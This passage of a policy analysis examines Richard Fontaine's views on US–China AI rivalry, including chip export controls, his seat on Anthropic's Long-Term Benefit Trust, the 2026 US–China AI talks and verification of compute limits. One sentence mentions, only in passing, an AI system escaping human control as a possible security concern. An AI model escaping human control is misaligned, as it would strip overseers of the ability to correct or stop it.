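In his 2023 essay, Fontaine worries instead about losses to allied countries whose companies sell to China, because their governments may refuse to cooperate if Washington asks too much. A control that cost Nvidia billions but required nothing of Japan or the Netherlands would pass his test more easily than a cheaper one that made companies in both countries give up major customers. The test gives little guidance on how much American revenue is worth sacrificing.

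### Do better methods make chips matter less?

The hardest objection to answer is that the US lead shrank while Washington was tightening its controls. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 12–14 months to about two or three months over that period. It also argues that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable, which would make a short lead worth less. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

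These figures don't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how small the gap would have been without them. Chinese developers also had access to chips that were smuggled, rented or bought before the rules tightened. Popularity on OpenRouter partly reflects low prices, as Asia Society acknowledges. If both sides adopt more efficient methods, the side with more chips keeps its advantage, because it can use the freed compute to run more experiments or serve more customers.

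Even so, a gap of two or three months is a weak result for a policy meant to hold China back, and supporters need to show that the lead in chips produces a lead in something other than the quality of the best models. Feith would answer that a country with several times the compute can run far more AI systems at once, even if its best model is only slightly better. That is plausible, but running more systems is a different benefit from keeping China's best models years behind.

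*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes a middle position, arguing that denying China the most advanced chip technology makes sense but that export restrictions are not enough on their own. Fontaine's scattered remarks are closest to this view. He has supported building up American technology more explicitly than restricting China's, and where he accepts restrictions, he wants them narrow enough for allies to join.

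## AI safety, cooperation with China and his role at Anthropic

In most of his writing about China, Fontaine treats AI as one of several fields in which the two countries compete. His most direct known comment on what AI might do came in June 2025, when he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The comment is four sentences long and appeared in a company press release, so it is limited evidence of his views, but in it he makes a claim about timing that is absent from his earlier known work.

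### What he said on joining the Trust

Anthropic quotes Fontaine as saying that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to profoundly change economies, security and society) is "on the near-term horizon". He said companies must therefore consider its implications for "our security, our jobs, and our human interactions". His conversations with the Trust's team and with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, had persuaded him that it takes these challenges seriously.

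Fontaine gave no date. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said three months later in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that he expected transformative capabilities within three years, but he advised listeners to discount the forecast somewhat. Fontaine may have had a similar period in mind. He also did not define "security", which could cover Chinese military power, cyberattacks or an AI system that escapes human control.

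In his statement, Fontaine asked companies to think about the consequences of AI, advice that would apply whichever country was ahead. He did not mention China, chips or democracies. Dario Amodei raised geopolitics in the same release, saying he had long believed that "ensuring democratic nations maintain leadership in responsible AI development is essential". Fontaine would probably agree, since he and Cohen proposed the T-12 with a similar hope.

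### His views before and after ChatGPT

The statement differs from the 2020 essay on every point that matters here.

| | Cohen and Fontaine, 2020 | Fontaine, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | Autocracies shape new technologies and gain power from them | AI disrupts security, jobs and human interactions |
| Who must act? | Democratic governments, together | Companies, with the Trust's help in Anthropic's case |
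| How soon? | The winners gain an advantage lasting decades | Transformative AI is near |
| What is China's part? | A technological peer and the main rival | Not mentioned |

The essay and the statement differ mostly because they had different subjects. The essay was about how states should organise themselves, while the statement explained why a foreign policy analyst was joining a company's governance body. The release of ChatGPT was not a turning point in how he wrote about China. His 2023 essay on neutrality and his 2024 book with Blackwill, both published after it, still treat technology as a contest between governments. He also still worries about rival states. In *The Axis of Upheaval Goes to War*, a recent essay listed by CNAS, he and Andrea Kendall-Taylor argue that America's adversaries are refining their cooperation and making one another more dangerous to the United States.

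The timing may reflect a change of view. In 2020 he and Cohen wanted an informal club that would meet about once a year and grow over five years, a slow schedule for anyone expecting AI to transform society soon. The two positions are compatible, because a transformation that begins soon could still benefit the winners for decades. But he has not publicly explained what persuaded him that the transformation was close. Anthropic also used the term "transformative AI" well before he joined, so he may have adopted the company's vocabulary along with its outlook.

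Different policy advice would be a clearer sign that Fontaine's view has changed. The main recommendations of the 2024 book, such as a bigger defence budget, would take years to carry out. If transformative AI is near, measures that work quickly, such as chip controls or an agreement with Beijing on AI incidents, should rank higher. No known work by Fontaine reorders his priorities in this way.

### The 2026 talks with Beijing

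The American and Chinese governments discussed AI repeatedly in 2026. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Fontaine's colleague Jacob Stokes. The Wire China relayed unconfirmed American media reports that the agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

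Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares what the two governments announced afterwards. The United States said they had agreed to establish a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. China said more loosely that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control.

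Trump's public position was less cooperative than his officials' work. At the White House, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted the private talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, thought the summit might be remembered as "a fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry preferred ceremony to action.

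According to the American account of the September summit, the next exchange on AI would take place by November. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the announcement of an online discussion on November 23, described the two countries as moving forward with the formal dialogue and the emergency channel.

Fontaine is not known to have commented publicly on any of these AI talks, though he may have discussed them in interviews. He and Blackwill wanted Washington to seek a long-term equilibrium with China, and an incident channel fits that aim easily because neither side has to give up any capability. It is much harder to guess whether he would accept a limit on how powerful an AI system either country may build.

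His colleagues Stokes and Daniel Remler have said more. Before the May summit, they urged Trump to talk to Xi about military AI. According to the summary published by CNAS, they argued that the two countries could agree on measures to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic constraints on military innovation.

### Keeping a lead while agreeing on limits

The measures Stokes and Remler favoured avoid the hardest part of the problem. Lonergan classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps like those Washington and Moscow took during the Cold War to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they include no way to verify or enforce compliance.

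Actual limits on AI would conflict with the aim of staying ahead. A lead can leave room for caution, because a developer that is a year ahead can test a model for months and still release it first. But the country behind has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it behind. Chip controls make this worse, since Washington would be asking Beijing for restraint while refusing to sell it the best hardware. Each government would also worry that the other might secretly break an agreement.

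Verification is meant to address that last fear by letting each side check the other's behaviour. If the two countries agreed to limit the compute used to train any model, they would first have to declare their large data centres. Inspectors or monitoring equipment could then check how many AI chips each centre held and how it was using them, and testers could examine the finished models for forbidden abilities. Chips are the natural thing to count for the same reasons that they are easier to control than data or algorithms.

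Such an agreement would have the same weaknesses as chip controls. Smuggled chips would be missing from the declarations, and a company could rent compute in a third country. More efficient training methods would gradually let developers build dangerous models below the agreed limit. Inspectors might also learn military or commercial secrets. Perfect verification would still not give a country that was behind a reason to stay behind.

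Stokes comes closest to this subject when he recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. He also recommends setting performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. He proposes American monitoring rather than mutual inspection, but a verified agreement would need much the same measurements.

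Some of Stokes's other recommendations would make an agreement harder to reach. He wants Washington to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. Chinese officials who knew of such plans would be less willing to let American inspectors into their data centres. Stokes accepts that rivalry and the need for coordination will be "in a state of constant tension", and wants policymakers to manage that tension without expecting to resolve it.

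Stokes also questions an assumption behind the race, that AGI would automatically make either country dominant. A government would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, he argues, and might sometimes fail. This is more cautious than the claim in the 2020 essay that whoever shapes new technologies gains an advantage for decades. If Stokes is right, finishing second by a few months would matter less, and a limit that slowed both sides would be less risky. He adds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley.

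Remler goes further in *Red Lines* (2026), another CNAS report. He wants policymakers to stop thinking in terms of an "AI race" and to measure the absolute risks of Chinese systems. A Chinese model that helps criminals attack a hospital is dangerous even if the best American model is a year ahead of it. This view is closer to Fontaine's 2025 statement, which expressed concern about AI's effects on people, than to the national rankings in his 2020 essay.

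### What the Trust does

AI companies face a smaller version of the same conflict between speed and caution. Brian Israel, an Anthropic lawyer, told TIME that a company gains from bringing the best model to market early, but its safety researchers become more confident in a model the longer they test it. Anthropic created the Trust partly so that such decisions would not always be based on commercial pressure.

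The Trust owns a special class of shares that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), it fills four of the seven board seats, although one of the four was vacant in early October 2026. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. They would concentrate on extreme events, for instance by ensuring that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new members in consultation with the company.

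Fontaine was one of four trustees of Anthropic's trust in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The others were Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. A fifth place was empty.

The extent of the trustees' power is hard to establish. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions but operates under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. In 2023, the company mentioned only a right to be notified of certain major changes, and said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

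Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for its planned stock-market listing, says that a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, which do not include the election of the Trust's directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, which he thinks resembles a body for good corporate governance more than one for AI safety. Whether or not he is right, Fontaine has an equal voice with a few colleagues in choosing most of the board, but no direct say over what Anthropic tells the US government about chips.

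### Whether his two roles conflict

Anthropic campaigns for strict chip controls. Chhabra said the company emphasises them because hardware is America's main advantage for the next several years. He also said the United States should not try to make the race close, and he wanted more controls on the components and servicing of chipmaking equipment. In July 2026 Dario Amodei again called for tighter controls on the ingredients of AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

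Anthropic has a commercial interest here as well as a security argument. Chhabra said that American chips should not help Chinese data centres compete with American companies, which include Anthropic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the broader complaint that some people who promote the idea of a race with China are sincere, but others want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns.

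As a trustee, Fontaine owns no shares in Anthropic and does not share in its profits. The company pays trustees only for their time and service. This rule removes the strongest financial incentive, but a trustee might still gain in other ways, such as by taking a job at the company. Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that Fontaine wants a job there.

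The more serious concern is about CNAS, because researchers who work for Fontaine write about chips and other matters that affect Anthropic's business. Remler and Ben Hayum have written for CNAS about "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models and use their output to improve their own. Other CNAS work discusses restrictions on Chinese AI models, which compete with Anthropic's. A researcher could notice that a particular conclusion would suit the company Fontaine helps to oversee, even without any instructions from him.

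Fontaine supported export controls before Anthropic existed, which suggests that the company did not change his mind about them. He and Cohen proposed restricting chipmaking equipment in 2020, and in 2023 he wrote that outpacing China would require limiting it. His position is also milder than Anthropic's. He wants to make as few demands on allies as possible, while the controls on components and servicing that Chhabra favours would fall partly on Dutch and Japanese firms. Since joining the Trust, he has made no known public appeal for tighter chip controls. CNAS has also published Remler's criticism of the "AI race" framing, which is in some tension with Amodei's emphasis on keeping democracies ahead.

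Fontaine's biography on the CNAS website discloses his seat on the Trust, along with his other outside post as head of the Trilateral Commission's North America group. But someone reading a CNAS paper on chips may never open the chief executive's biography, so a note in the paper itself would be more useful.

Donations to CNAS could create a separate conflict, since Anthropic's description of the rule on trustees' finances does not mention their employers. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* puts CNAS's 2024 revenue at about $14.1 million, so a $1 million gift from an AI company or a chipmaker would have been roughly 7% of its income. The total does not identify the donors, and a gift from Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, would raise the same question as one from Anthropic.
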